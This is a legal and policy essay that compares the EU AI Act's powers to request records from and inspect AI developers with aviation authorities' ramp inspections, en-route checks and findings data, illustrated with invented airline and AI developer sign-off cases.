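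A company that offers both a model and a chatbot could receive two letters with nearly identical titles, one requiring a reply and the other not. Each must state its legal basis, so the company's lawyers can tell them apart. Companies have an incentive to ignore the voluntary letter, because not replying breaks no rule and a careless reply can lead to a fine. Silence is still a poor strategy in most cases, since the AI Office can follow up with a decision or an on-site inspection, during which officials may copy records themselves.

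For AI systems, the AI Office can also order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Article 91 contains no such power for models, and the Office has no express way to make model providers keep their records while it decides what to request. A provider that deleted logs after receiving a letter asking for them would, however, risk a fine for failing to comply.

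### The trail that a sign-off leaves

The two invented companies each have a sign-off rule, one for new models and the other for deferred repairs. Following either rule creates a series of records, and the authorities have different rights to those records.

| Trace | At the airline | Can the FAA demand it? | At the AI developer | Can the AI Office demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The approved procedure for deferring the repair | Yes | The plan for testing the safeguards | Yes, as part of the evaluation documents |
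| Raw results | The mechanic's log entry on the fault | Yes | Every test input and output | Some samples arrive with the Model Report; the rest on request, if necessary to assess compliance |
| Objections | A mechanic's note or safety report | Yes, if it belongs to a required record; protected reports have limits on their use | A tester's email or chat message | On request, if the company kept it and the AI Office thinks to ask |
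| Signature | The signed deferral, with the time | Yes | The officer's approval, with the time | Yes, as a key decision |
| Version history | Edits to the form in the maintenance software | Probably, as part of an inspection | Edits to the approval form and versions of the model | On request; framework changelogs arrive automatically |
| Actual use | The flight's departure record | Yes | The log of who used the model and when | On request, if necessary to assess compliance |

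The AI Office can in principle obtain nearly everything in the table, but it has to know more beforehand to get some records than others. It receives the framework and the Model Report automatically, and it can easily name the test plan or the signature in a request, but it will not receive a tester's objection unless it asks. The code treats room to challenge safety decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but it does not expressly require the company to record each challenge. Objections are valuable evidence because the person who writes one usually knows the test well and has nothing to gain by playing down the problem.

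### A complete file for a broken rule

Suppose the developer's file contains a test plan dated 2 March, good results from 6 March, one tester's objection with a reply, and the officer's signature from 16 March. The file has every document the framework requires, and each one is genuine. But engineers started using the model on 9 March, a week before the officer signed. Staff had also retrained it after the tests, so the engineers were using version 17, while the results are for version 14.

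If the AI Office asks for evidence that the officer approved the model, the company can send this file without a false word in it. The breach appears only when an official sets the first entry in the usage log beside the time of the signature, and the version number in the log beside the one in the test results. A letter that would expose it might ask, for each model that reached a capability threshold since January, for three exports taken directly from the company's computer systems:

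- the version and date of every safeguard test
- the time at which the approval system recorded the signature
- the first 20 uses of the model by any employee, with the version used

Signatories may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling their records of key decisions. Whoever then assembles the file will know what interests the officials, and may leave out an untidy document without thinking of it as concealment. Exports of the original records leave less room for such omissions than a narrative with attachments.

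The airline's inspector can make an easier comparison. The supervisor's form is marked as signed at 01:50, and the aircraft left at 02:10. If the maintenance software created the entry at 02:47, the supervisor signed after departure. The supervisor might persuade a colleague to alter the software's record, but could not alter the departure time, which air traffic control and the airport also record.

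Few outsiders hold comparable records about an AI developer, the main exception being independent evaluators. When they test a model before its release, the code allows them to tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which gives officials an account that the developer did not write. A company that provides the developer's computers would know when the machines were busy but probably not which version of a model its customer was running, and Article 91 does not oblige it to answer the Office's requests.

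A breach can leave perfectly consistent records, as when the officer signs on time, for the right version, without having read the results. Timestamps and approval rates can raise suspicion. An airline supervisor who approves 23 deferrals in four minutes has not considered each of them, and an officer who has approved 60 models out of 60 may not be exercising much judgment. But the officer may also have sat in on the tests and known the results before the form arrived. The AI Office can ask by letter, but the reply will come from whoever the company authorises to answer, probably after its lawyers have read it, so an official who wants the officer's own account has to speak to the officer.

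## Entering premises and questioning staff

An aviation inspector who doubts that a supervisor read a risk assessment before signing it can ask the supervisor in the hangar, then ask a mechanic the same question before the two have talked. The AI Office has similar powers at a company that offers a chatbot, but only when it is supervising the chatbot. When it supervises the model inside the chatbot, it has no express right to enter the building or interview anyone.

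### A visit to an airline's main base

Article 4 of Regulation No 965/2012, the EU's rules for air operators, lets inspectors enter premises and operating sites, examine and copy records and procedures, and ask for oral explanations on site. An operator's main base usually houses its management, operations control centre and much of its maintenance. It helps inspectors to read the manuals beforehand, so they know what should be happening in each room.

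| Where inspectors go | Whom they question | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Hangar | Mechanics and the supervisor on shift | The work on the aircraft with the current maintenance instructions |
| Tool and parts stores | The storekeeper | Calibration dates and parts certificates with the maintenance manual |
| Operations control | Dispatchers | Tonight's flights with the list of postponed repairs |
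| Training and rostering offices | Instructors and schedulers | Training and rest records with the operations manual |
| Management offices | The accountable executive and the safety manager | Recent decisions about risk with the safety management system (SMS) |

Inspectors can check compliance with many US rules by questioning staff. Under Part 121, an airline's manual must identify the maintenance work that has to be inspected by someone other than the mechanic who did it. The airline must also give maintenance staff at least 24 consecutive hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent within a month. The forms may show two signatures and a proper rest day, but if an inspector asks who looked at the engine last night and everyone names only the mechanic who did the work, the second signature was probably a formality.

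Staff may hold back to protect a colleague or because they fear for their own licence. Under the Pilot's Bill of Rights, a 2012 US law, the FAA must normally tell the licence holders it investigates, including mechanics, that they need not reply to its letter of investigation and that it will not hold silence against them. An inspector is therefore likely to learn more by asking how the night shift usually works than by asking who made a particular mistake.

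### No right of entry for models

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act cover the supervision of model providers. They provide for requests, evaluations and corrective measures, and let the Commission make a company's commitments binding, but they contain no express power to enter premises or interview staff. Neither the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), nor the Act's own introductory explanation in *Recital 164*, reproduced by another firm, Mishcon de Reya, lists such a power.

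The Commission could rely on Article 89, under which the AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including whether they follow the Code of Practice. I would not expect this to allow entry without consent, because EU case law has long required a clear legal basis. In *Hoechst* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in the private activities of any person, including a company. When EU legislators have wanted officials to enter offices, they have specified what the officials may do there.

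*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) overstates the AI Office's powers. It lists the powers of national authorities, including unannounced inspections and entry to business premises, then says the AI Office has "similar powers" over providers of the most capable models. The AI Office can likewise demand documents and source code, but Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act give it no similar power to enter premises. The European Commission's implementing regulation does not give evaluators access to a provider's employees, though it lets them obtain the same access to a model as those employees have.

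The AI Office can still ask to visit, and a company may agree. Officials would learn something from meeting the people who test the model, but the company would choose the date, the rooms and probably the staff. It could also decline the visit without breaking any of these articles.

### The systems that Article 75a covers

National market surveillance authorities check products on sale in the EU, from toys to machinery, and may enter a company's premises to do so. The AI Act of 2024 gave the AI Office the same powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, as the deleted passages in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made the AI Office solely responsible for such systems, widened the range of systems covered, and set out the inspection powers in a new Article 75a.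 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) therefore calls these powers "clarified" rather than new. The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026).

The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Even where one company developed both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise systems related to products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

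The AI Office normally supervises a developer's own chatbot, even if the developer moves it to a subsidiary. If an unrelated retailer builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority supervises that chatbot. A company that releases a model but no product has no system for the AI Office to inspect.

### What officials may do during an inspection

Article 75a(4) resembles the inspection rules in EU competition law. *What to expect during dawn raids* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) had already noted the same resemblance in the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms and in the draft AI Act.

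| Power | What officials may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Enter the company's business premises, land or property | Only in the EU |
| Examination | Read books, data and other material on any medium | The material must be relevant to their tasks |
| Copying | Take or obtain copies and extracts | As for examination |
| Questions | Ask staff or representatives for oral or written explanations and record the answers | The questions must relate to the inspection's subject and purpose |
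| Seals | Seal premises, books and records | Only for the inspection, and only as far as necessary |
| Police help | Obtain help from the national authority, which can call the police | Only if someone opposes or obstructs the inspection |

Officials may look at data on any medium, so at a company's office they could read logs stored in another country if staff at that office can open them. They can also inspect remotely. The right of entry covers the company's own business premises, but probably not a data centre it rents from someone else. It also excludes employees' homes, which the Commission may search in competition cases if a judge agrees. This could matter at a company whose engineers often work from home.

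The right to question staff is the largest difference from a request for information. Officials can question a junior tester instead of whoever the company authorises to reply, and can follow up a vague answer immediately. But in *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts but not to admit an infringement. If the same principle applies here, officials could ask when engineers first used a model, but could not require the company to admit that using it was illegal.

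Article 75a does not expressly oblige individual employees to answer, and the penalties fall on the company. The AI Office can fine a company for defying an inspection decision, and can add daily payments until the company submits or gives correct and complete answers. On the most natural reading of the text, each daily payment is limited to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could pay up to about €2.7 million a day.

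Seals protect paper documents better than data. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON Energie €38 million over a broken seal on a room that held documents from an inspection. At an AI developer, someone could delete a log without breaking the seal. The AI Office would therefore need to combine a seal with an order to preserve data, which Article 75a also allows.

### When a judge has to agree

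In some EU countries, officials need a judge's permission for an inspection, particularly if they may have to use force. The AI Office must apply for permission in those cases, and may also apply as a precaution if it expects resistance. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement and how serious it would be. The judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

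Under Article 75a, the AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation, but it can use its inspection powers before then. It could therefore legally inspect a chatbot provider as routinely as an aviation authority inspects an airline, but inspecting without suspicion would be risky. The judge may ask for the grounds, and in competition cases the EU's courts require the Commission to have reasonably serious indications of an infringement before it orders an inspection.

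The AI Office also needs to keep good notes of how its suspicions arise. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled inspection decisions against French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews behind its suspicions. The AI Office might have the same problem if it relied on phone calls with a worried engineer without recording them properly.

### Whether an inspection can come as a surprise

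Article 75a refers to Article 14(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on market surveillance. Point (d) of Article 14(4) is the power to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products", though Article 75a itself does not use the word "unannounced". Point (e) is the power to enter premises that a company uses for its business in order to find non-compliance and obtain evidence.

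The 2019 regulation does not define "unannounced" in that article, but the word ordinarily means that officials arrive without telling the company first. Article 75a is consistent with this, since it requires the AI Office to inform the national authority before an inspection but to tell the provider the inspection's subject and purpose only when conducting it.

A company's lawyers might argue that "of products" applies to the whole of point (d), so that officials may arrive unannounced to look at a product but not to search an office. This is a narrow reading, because point (e) covers entry to obtain evidence and does not require notice.

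The more serious objection is that a company may be entitled to two weeks' warning of an inspection. Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, which also applies to the AI Office's work on systems, gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", unless the matter is too urgent, and a decision to inspect might count as one of these. But that reading would make the power to inspect unannounced almost useless except in emergencies, so a court would more likely apply the ten days to corrective measures, such as an order to withdraw a product.

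Even so, more people would know about the visit than about an aviation inspector's trip to a hangar at 2 a.m., because the national authority must know, and perhaps also a judge and the police. Market surveillance authorities may make a simpler check without telling others, by acquiring samples under a cover identity. For a chatbot, that could mean opening an ordinary account.

### How the inspection rules changed in negotiation

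The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have left the details of the AI Office's powers over AI systems to a later implementing act. The member states, negotiating in the Council, wrote them into the law. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft dated 12 February, already contained the provisions on entry, copying, questioning and judicial authorisation. Other provisions changed before the final version.

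| Subject | Council draft, February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Inspections "announced or unannounced" | A reference to the 2019 regulation, which contains "unannounced" |
| Seals | Not in the list of powers | Included |
| Lawyers' and journalists' material | Express protection | No separate clause |
| Use of collected information | No express limit in the inspection articles | Only for the purpose of the AI Act |

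Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that an earlier draft would have required the AI Office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, while the February version only allowed it to. The report described this as a loss of some freedoms in exchange for a stronger basis for investigation. But making proceedings optional gives the Office more freedom, though it also makes it easier for the Office to do nothing.

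Removing the clause on lawyers' material probably changes little, because the AI Office must still respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice protects a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, but in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) it refused the same protection to correspondence with in-house lawyers in competition inspections. If that rule also applies to the AI Office's inspections, a developer could not withhold its safety reviews simply by copying in-house lawyers into the emails.

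The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it became law on 8 July.

### From the chatbot to the model behind it

If the AI Office inspects a developer's chatbot, it would want to know whether the company followed the safety framework for the underlying model. But that framework serves the duties of model providers, and the AI Office has no right to enter premises to check compliance with those duties.

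There is a good practical case for letting the inspection cover the framework. The same team may test the model and the chatbot, record both results in one database and send them to the same officer. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as its training to refuse certain requests, while others are filters around it. An official who wants to know why the chatbot produced something harmful has to look at both kinds.

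This case became stronger on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act began to ban systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick, the ban can cover a system not designed for this if such outputs are foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. Officials checking a chatbot against this ban would have good reason to read its safeguard tests, ask who approved them and find out which version of the model the testers used.

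The case against using inspections of AI systems to supervise models rests mainly on the structure of the Act. The AI Office may inspect "to carry out the tasks assigned to it under this Section", meaning the section on market surveillance. The Act covers the supervision of models in a different section, with its own powers. The legislators did let the supervision of models help investigations of systems. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system for lack of information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The legislators could also have let inspections of systems serve the supervision of models, but they did not.

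The duties also differ. For now, a chatbot provider's main duties under the Act are to avoid banned practices and to be transparent, for example by telling people they are talking to a machine. The requirements for high-risk systems, including risk and quality management, start to apply only on 2 December 2027, and many chatbots will not be high-risk. A developer's rule about models that could help make biological weapons has little to do with whether its chatbot labels synthetic images.

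Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use information from an inspection "only for the purpose of this Regulation". "This Regulation" is the whole AI Act, including the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55. The clause therefore prevents the Commission from using the documents in a competition case, for example, but does not on its face prevent it from using them to supervise a model. The main difficulty for the AI Office is what officials may look for during an inspection.

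Competition law suggests that a court would distinguish what inspectors find by chance from what they were alerted to beforehand. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry based on information it had found by chance during an inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), it annulled inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials beforehand about a separate suspicion, and they had then found documents about it. The explanations at the start of the European Union's amending law support this distinction, since they forbid the AI Office to use a related general power to get round the limits on its specified powers.

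An inspection of a chatbot could therefore probably cover the parts of a safety framework that govern the chatbot's own safeguards. If officials found evidence of another breach in those records, they could follow up by requesting information about the model. But using the chatbot as a pretext to audit the whole framework would be legally risky. No court has yet ruled on Article 75a, so a company could contest even the narrower inspection.

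### Hearing from staff without an inspection

Employees can also report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office themselves, through a whistleblower tool the Commission opened in November 2025. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This makes the tool more useful than an anonymous letter, because officials can ask which log to request or which version of a model the engineers used.

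Under the Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain about an AI system, and the AI Office can inspect in response. For models, only companies that build products on the model have a formal right to complain, under Article 89. An engineer can report a problem with a model through the tool, and officials can use the information, but the report does not give them any right of entry.

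Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches. The directive forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish a worker for a protected report. If the worker shows they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove it acted for another reason. The protection depends on national laws in the EU, so a researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it. US airline employees have had similar protection since 2000, under a law that lets them complain to the Department of Labor if an airline retaliates against them for reporting a safety violation.

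A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff may hesitate to talk to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

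It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company needs rules on confidential information, and a researcher could break them while raising a valid concern. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched this happen may decide that talking to an evaluator or the AI Office is not worth the risk.

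Interviews during an inspection give some protection to employees who disclose information. If officials question ten people and only one has something to report, the company cannot easily tell who revealed it. Employees are also answering an official's questions rather than volunteering information. This protection is weaker if a company lawyer sits in on every interview, and it is absent when the AI Office can only write letters.

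### Asking about the missing signature

At the invented airline, the inspector arrives at 2 a.m. and asks a mechanic when the supervisor normally signs deferred repairs. The mechanic says at the end of the shift, when things are quiet. The inspector then asks the supervisor to explain the risk assessment for an aircraft that left an hour ago, and the supervisor has to open the file to find out what the fault was. Within 15 minutes, the inspector knows that the supervisor habitually signs late and which forms to compare with the departure times.

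At the fictional AI developer, the officer approved the model based on tests of version 14, although engineers had already been using version 17 for a week. If the AI Office is supervising only the model, it can write to the company, but the officer does not have to answer in person.

Suppose version 17 runs in the company's chatbot, and officials visit its office in Dublin to check the safeguards against sexual images. They ask a tester which version the tests covered, and the tester says version 14. They ask the officer whether anyone had mentioned the retraining. Both questions concern the chatbot's own safeguards, so they fall within the inspection. If an engineer adds that the team had been using the model since 9 March, officials can record the answer and later request the usage logs under Article 91. The company would have time to prepare its reply, but it would risk a fine if the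 reply contradicted the logs or the recorded answer.

If the framework's rule concerned only biological weapons, the officials would have no good reason to ask about it in Dublin. They would depend on an engineer using the whistleblower tool. A message giving the two version numbers and the date of first use would be enough for them to make a precise request. In a team of five, though, the company might work out who sent the message if the officials asked for exactly those logs. The AI Office could protect the engineer by asking for the same records for every model since January, though it would then have more to read.

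## Checking aircraft on the ramp and crews in flight

Hangar staff can tell an inspector how the night shift usually works. The inspector can check their account by examining an aircraft the shift has just released, or by sitting behind the pilots while they fly it.

### How inspectors choose an aircraft

Inspectors in the EU's ramp inspection programme come from the country where the aircraft lands. Subpart RAMP of the European Commission's Regulation No 965/2012 covers aircraft whose operators are overseen by another country's authority, so a French inspector may check a Spanish or an Indian airliner in Paris. The inspector did not certify the airline and so has no earlier approval to defend.

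The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) coordinates the programme. According to its *Ramp Inspection Manual (RIM)* (2022), EASA sets each participating country a yearly target for every busy operator. The target depends on how much the operator flies and how far EASA trusts it or its home authority. The targets are confidential. Inspectors should not exceed them without a documented safety reason, which leaves time for operators that nobody has checked recently.

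Countries outside this target system can calculate a minimum number of inspections by counting one for each foreign operator that landed there at least 50 times in the past year, 0.2 for each operator that landed less often, and one for every 2,000 landings. A country with 40 frequent operators, 30 occasional ones and 60,000 landings should make at least 40 + 6 + 30 = 76 inspections.

At least every four months, EASA sends authorities a list of operators to inspect first, such as airlines whose earlier inspections suggest a problem or foreign airlines flying to the EU for the first time. Inspectors may depart from their plan after a series of incidents or a tip from a whistleblower.

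### What two inspectors can check before the next departure

Inspectors normally work in pairs and start once the engines are off. One walks around the aircraft while the other meets the captain and asks when the next flight leaves. Their checklist has 53 items.

| Area | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flight deck | 24 | Pilots' licences, manuals, flight preparation, the technical log |
| Cabin | 14 | Seat belts, emergency exits, oxygen |
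| Condition of the aircraft | 11 | Doors, tyres, engines, leaks |
| Cargo | 3 | Dangerous goods, secure loading |
| General | 1 | Anything the other items do not cover |

The walk around a single-aisle aircraft should take 10 to 15 minutes, and around a larger one no more than 25. Inspectors may use torches and mirrors, but they ask the crew to open panels. They can check a sample of the life jackets. They should leave the crew 8 to 10 undisturbed minutes to start the next flight.

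Under the regulation, inspectors must make "all possible efforts" to avoid delaying the aircraft unreasonably. If time is short, they check only the items that matter most for safety. EASA's manual allows a delay when, for example, a tyre looks worn beyond its limits or a pilot cannot produce a valid licence.

Inspectors may call the airline's representative shortly before they arrive, so the visit is not always a complete surprise. A few minutes' warning matters less here than it would in an office, because nobody can replace a tyre in that time.

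Inspectors can also breath-test pilots and cabin crew. They confirm a positive result with another test at least 15 minutes later, and treat an unjustified refusal as positive. EASA's *Minutes of Meeting Ramp Inspection Forum (RIF) 2025* (2025), from a conference of authorities and operators, records few positive results.

### What each finding triggers

| Result | Influence on safety | Response |
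|---|---|---|
| General remark | No breach | Inspectors tell the captain |
| Category 1 finding | Minor | Inspectors tell the captain and enter it in a shared database |
| Category 2 finding | Significant | The authority also informs the operator and its home authority, and asks the operator for evidence of a correction |
| Category 3 finding | Major | The authority also acts at once, by restricting the flight, requiring a correction, grounding the aircraft or banning the operator |

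After a category 3 finding, the authority must ground the aircraft if the crew seems likely to fly without correcting the problem. An aircraft with a category 2 finding can normally leave, but in Britain the CAA's *AMC1 ARO.RAMP.135(a) Follow-up actions on findings* allows inspectors to require action before the flight if several category 2 findings together justify it.

Inspectors can also use a harmless defect to learn how an airline handles defects. Suppose an inspector notices a dent near a door. Under EASA's manual, the inspector should wait until the crew has finished its pre-flight check, then find out whether anyone noticed the dent, compared it with the manufacturer's limits and recorded it. If the dent exceeds the limits, the inspector raises a category 3 finding. If it is within the limits and the airline has recorded it, there is no finding. If it is within the limits but nobody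 assessed or recorded it, the inspector raises a category 2 finding about the airline's handling of defects.

Operators complained at the 2025 forum that some inspectors raise findings before the crew has finished checking. EASA called the matter delicate. An inspector who speaks up early may prevent a delay but will not learn whether the crew would have noticed the defect. EASA thought that inspections are meant to ensure a safe flight rather than to produce findings, so an early warning may be better. This is reasonable for the flight being inspected, although the authority learns less about the airline.

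### The results for 2025

Inspectors from 48 countries made 10,683 inspections of 1,229 operators in 2025, according to EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026). They checked an average of 44 items per inspection and raised 9,844 findings, or 0.92 per inspection. Of these findings, 4,754 were in category 1, 3,048 in category 2 and 2,042 in category 3.

The most common findings concerned the general condition of the aircraft's exterior, often a loose or missing fastener. The next most common item, with 1,218 findings, was how airlines report and repair defects. (EASA's breakdown by item adds up to 10,099 findings, slightly more than its overall total.)

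| Finding about the handling of defects | Category | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that anyone had identified or monitored a significant defect | 2 | 604 |
| A known defect that nobody had reported or assessed | 2 | 221 |
| Required maintenance that staff had not done, or not done as instructed | 3 | 146 |
| Maintenance that staff had not properly recorded | 2 | 120 |
| A deferred repair without the correct procedures | 3 | 30 |
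| A deferred repair still outstanding after its deadline | 3 | 6 |
| A log entry for maintenance that nobody had done | 3 | 2 |

Ramp inspectors are evidently good at spotting an aircraft that does not match its log. They found only two log entries for work that nobody had done. Such entries may be rare, but they are also hard to recognise on the ramp, because a false entry about a part behind a panel looks the same as a true one.

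Operators know the checklist and prepare for it. Moore (2026), in *SAFA Ramp Checks*, advises them to inspect one of their own aircraft first and to make sure that the log accounts for every visible defect. Moore sells a checklist app and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but it is sound. Preparing for a ramp inspection also tends to make flights safer, because the easiest way to pass the tyre check is to fit good tyres, whereas a company can improve a policy document for an official without changing anything else.

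### Watching a crew at work

In the United States, an airline must let an FAA inspector with the proper credentials onto the flight deck and provide a seat there. EU rules also allow officials onto the flight deck when their duties require it. During an en-route inspection, the inspector watches the crew prepare, listens to the radio and the pilots' conversation, and usually stays until the aircraft has parked.

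Much of what the inspector sees leaves no written record. A completed checklist does not show whether both pilots looked at the switches or one of them recited the answers from memory. Flight data can show that an approach was too fast, but not that the first officer noticed and was afraid to tell the captain. US airline crews are not allowed to hold unnecessary conversations below 10,000 feet during critical phases of flight. If they do, only the cockpit voice recorder captures it, and investigators normally play the recording only after an accident.

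En-route inspections also show how a crew copes with a postponed repair. An airline may be able to fly with a broken weather radar if the forecast shows no thunderstorms on the route. The records show that the dispatcher checked the forecast, but an inspector sitting behind the pilots can see whether they know the radar is broken and what they do if clouds build up ahead.

Some US operators are exempt from en-route inspections. In a fractional-ownership programme, several people each own a share of a private aircraft, and a management company maintains it and usually supplies the pilots. Section 91.1019 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA inspect these programmes at any time or place, except en route. A likely reason is that US law treats these flights as closer to private flying, with the owners in control of them. Inspectors can still examine the aircraft and records on the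 ground, but they depend on the company's reports to learn what happens on ordinary flights.

Crews behave differently when an official who could take action against their licences is sitting behind them. A faultless flight therefore shows that the pilots can follow the procedures, but it is weaker evidence that they do so on other days. A mistake is stronger evidence, because if pilots miss a step while trying to impress an inspector, they probably also miss it when nobody is watching, or the procedure is hard to follow.

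Airlines can reduce this effect by removing the threat of punishment. In a line operations safety audit, which the psychologist Robert Helmreich and colleagues at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s, trained observers ride on normal flights and keep the crews' identities confidential. Helmreich reported in the *BMJ* in 2000 that observers had seen errors on about two-thirds of flights, and that more than half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure. Pilots were evidently willing to break rules in front of an observer who would not report them. An authority cannot easily promise the same confidentiality, because it also has to enforce the rules.

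The AI Office has no equivalent of the en-route inspection. Article 75a does not expressly let officials watch employees work, even at a chatbot provider's office. Usage logs are a partial substitute. From them, officials could learn when engineers used a model, but not that a tester had asked them to wait.

### Whether the rule is bad or staff ignore it

The FAA's distinction between design and performance matters most after an inspector finds a problem. To judge a design, inspectors look at things such as who has responsibility and authority, what the procedure and its controls are, how the airline measures results, and how departments pass on information. They might ask the following questions about the design and performance of the invented airline's rule on deferred repairs.

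| Aspect | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the manual say who may refuse to release the aircraft? | When did someone last refuse? |
| Procedure | Could a new supervisor follow it at 2 a.m.? | Do supervisors follow it? |
| Control | Does the software block the release until someone has assessed the risk? | How often do staff override the block? |
| Measurement | Does the airline count late signatures? | Does its count match what inspectors find? |
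| Passing on information | Does the dispatcher learn about the repair? | Did last night's flight plan allow for it? |

The remedy depends on whether the design or the performance is at fault. Retraining the supervisor will not help much if the software releases aircraft without an assessment, and a better manual will not help if supervisors already ignore a good one. Poor performance can also be evidence of poor design. If staff at three airports make the same mistake, the procedure is a more likely cause than individual carelessness.

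### From single findings to the whole airline

One unrecorded dent tells an inspector little about an airline's safety management system (SMS), but the airline's response may reveal more. EASA's *SLIDO Q&A RIF 2025*, a set of answers to questions from the forum, explains that operators must identify the root cause of category 2 and 3 findings and have 30 days to respond. An airline that replies only that it reminded the mechanic probably has a weaker SMS than one that reviewed 200 similar repairs and found why staff had missed some. If an operator does not respond satisfactorily, usually within a year, the inspecting authority may close the finding as "no response".

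EASA also compares the number of findings with the number of inspections. In March 2026, the Free Press Journal's *Air India faces 1.96 safety finding ratio in Europe* reported that the airline's ratio had fallen from 1.96 to 1.76 after corrective measures. A ratio above 2 could lead to more inspections or operating restrictions, according to Business Today's *Europe aviation body raises concerns about safety lapses in Air India flights* (2026). An Air India official blamed an ageing fleet and a delayed refurbishment, and said that inspectors also count broken seats and worn markings.

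EASA said at the forum that the ratio is a reason to look more closely, "not a safety indicator", and warned against directly comparing operators. Operators said that national authorities enforce the rules inconsistently. Changes in guidance can also raise the number of findings even if the aircraft have not changed. EASA thought its 2022 updates might have done so, and in its manual it criticises the growing number of findings about corrosion that has no significant effect on safety.

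A single poor inspection also raises a small operator's ratio much more than a large one's. Suppose inspectors check one airline four times a year and another 100 times, and raise one finding each time, so both have a ratio of 1. If one inspection of each airline produces six extra findings, the small airline's ratio rises to 2.5 and the large one's to 1.06. EASA is reviewing how it calculates these averages.

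The type of finding is probably more informative than the number of findings. Ten faded signs may only mean that an airline has postponed some repainting, but three known defects that nobody assessed point to a fault in the SMS itself.

### Whether findings predict accidents

There is little evidence on whether ramp inspection findings predict accidents. EASA's yearly data include the number of findings but not which operators later have accidents. When asked how often investigators consult ramp inspections after an accident, EASA said it does not monitor why users log in to the database, though it occasionally receives requests for anonymised data.

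Accidents are also too rare to show easily whether a high ratio of findings is associated with a higher risk. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, each with a one in five million chance of a fatal accident. It has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, and an airline of the same size with twice the risk has an 82% chance. Researchers would need data on many airlines over many years to detect a link.

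Later violations are common enough to study, and the programme already assumes that past findings help to predict them, since inspectors concentrate on areas where an operator did badly before. This helps to catch problems but complicates the statistics, because inspectors will find more in the areas they check most closely, even if the airline is no worse than others. Comparing targeted inspections with a random sample would help to separate the effect of closer inspection from real differences between airlines.

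### Tracing a missing risk assessment

At the invented airline, a mechanic defers repairing an aircraft's weather radar, and the aircraft leaves at 02:10. The supervisor plans to write the risk assessment at the end of the shift. At 05:00 the aircraft lands in another EU country, where two inspectors are waiting.

One of the inspectors reads about the radar defect in the technical log. Moore notes that inspectors check whether deferred defects comply with the minimum equipment list. The radar defect complies because the forecast for the return flight is clear. The inspector then asks what the airline concluded about the risk. The captain calls the operations centre, where nobody can find an assessment.

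The radar is within limits, so the aircraft can leave once the airline has assessed the defect, and the inspector raises a category 2 finding. The rule about risk assessments is the airline's own, but under EASA's manual inspectors should report breaches of an operator's requirements even where these are stricter than the general rules.

The ramp inspectors cannot investigate the problem in the airline's hangar, but the airline's home authority receives their finding. The inspector assigned to the airline picks 40 recent deferrals and compares when the software created each assessment with when the aircraft departed. In 13 cases, the assessment was created after departure. The software lets mechanics release an aircraft without an assessment, so its design is at fault as well as the supervisor.

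The investigation began only because the supervisor had not yet filled in the form. If the supervisor had backdated it to 01:50 before the inspectors asked for it, the operations centre would have sent them a copy, and they would have had no reason to doubt it. The software's record of when the supervisor actually created the form was at the airline's main base.

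## Testing the AI model

A ramp inspector cannot see a part behind a panel until the crew opens it. Evaluators of an AI model start with less, because from outside they see only its answers. The access the company gives them determines what else they can examine.

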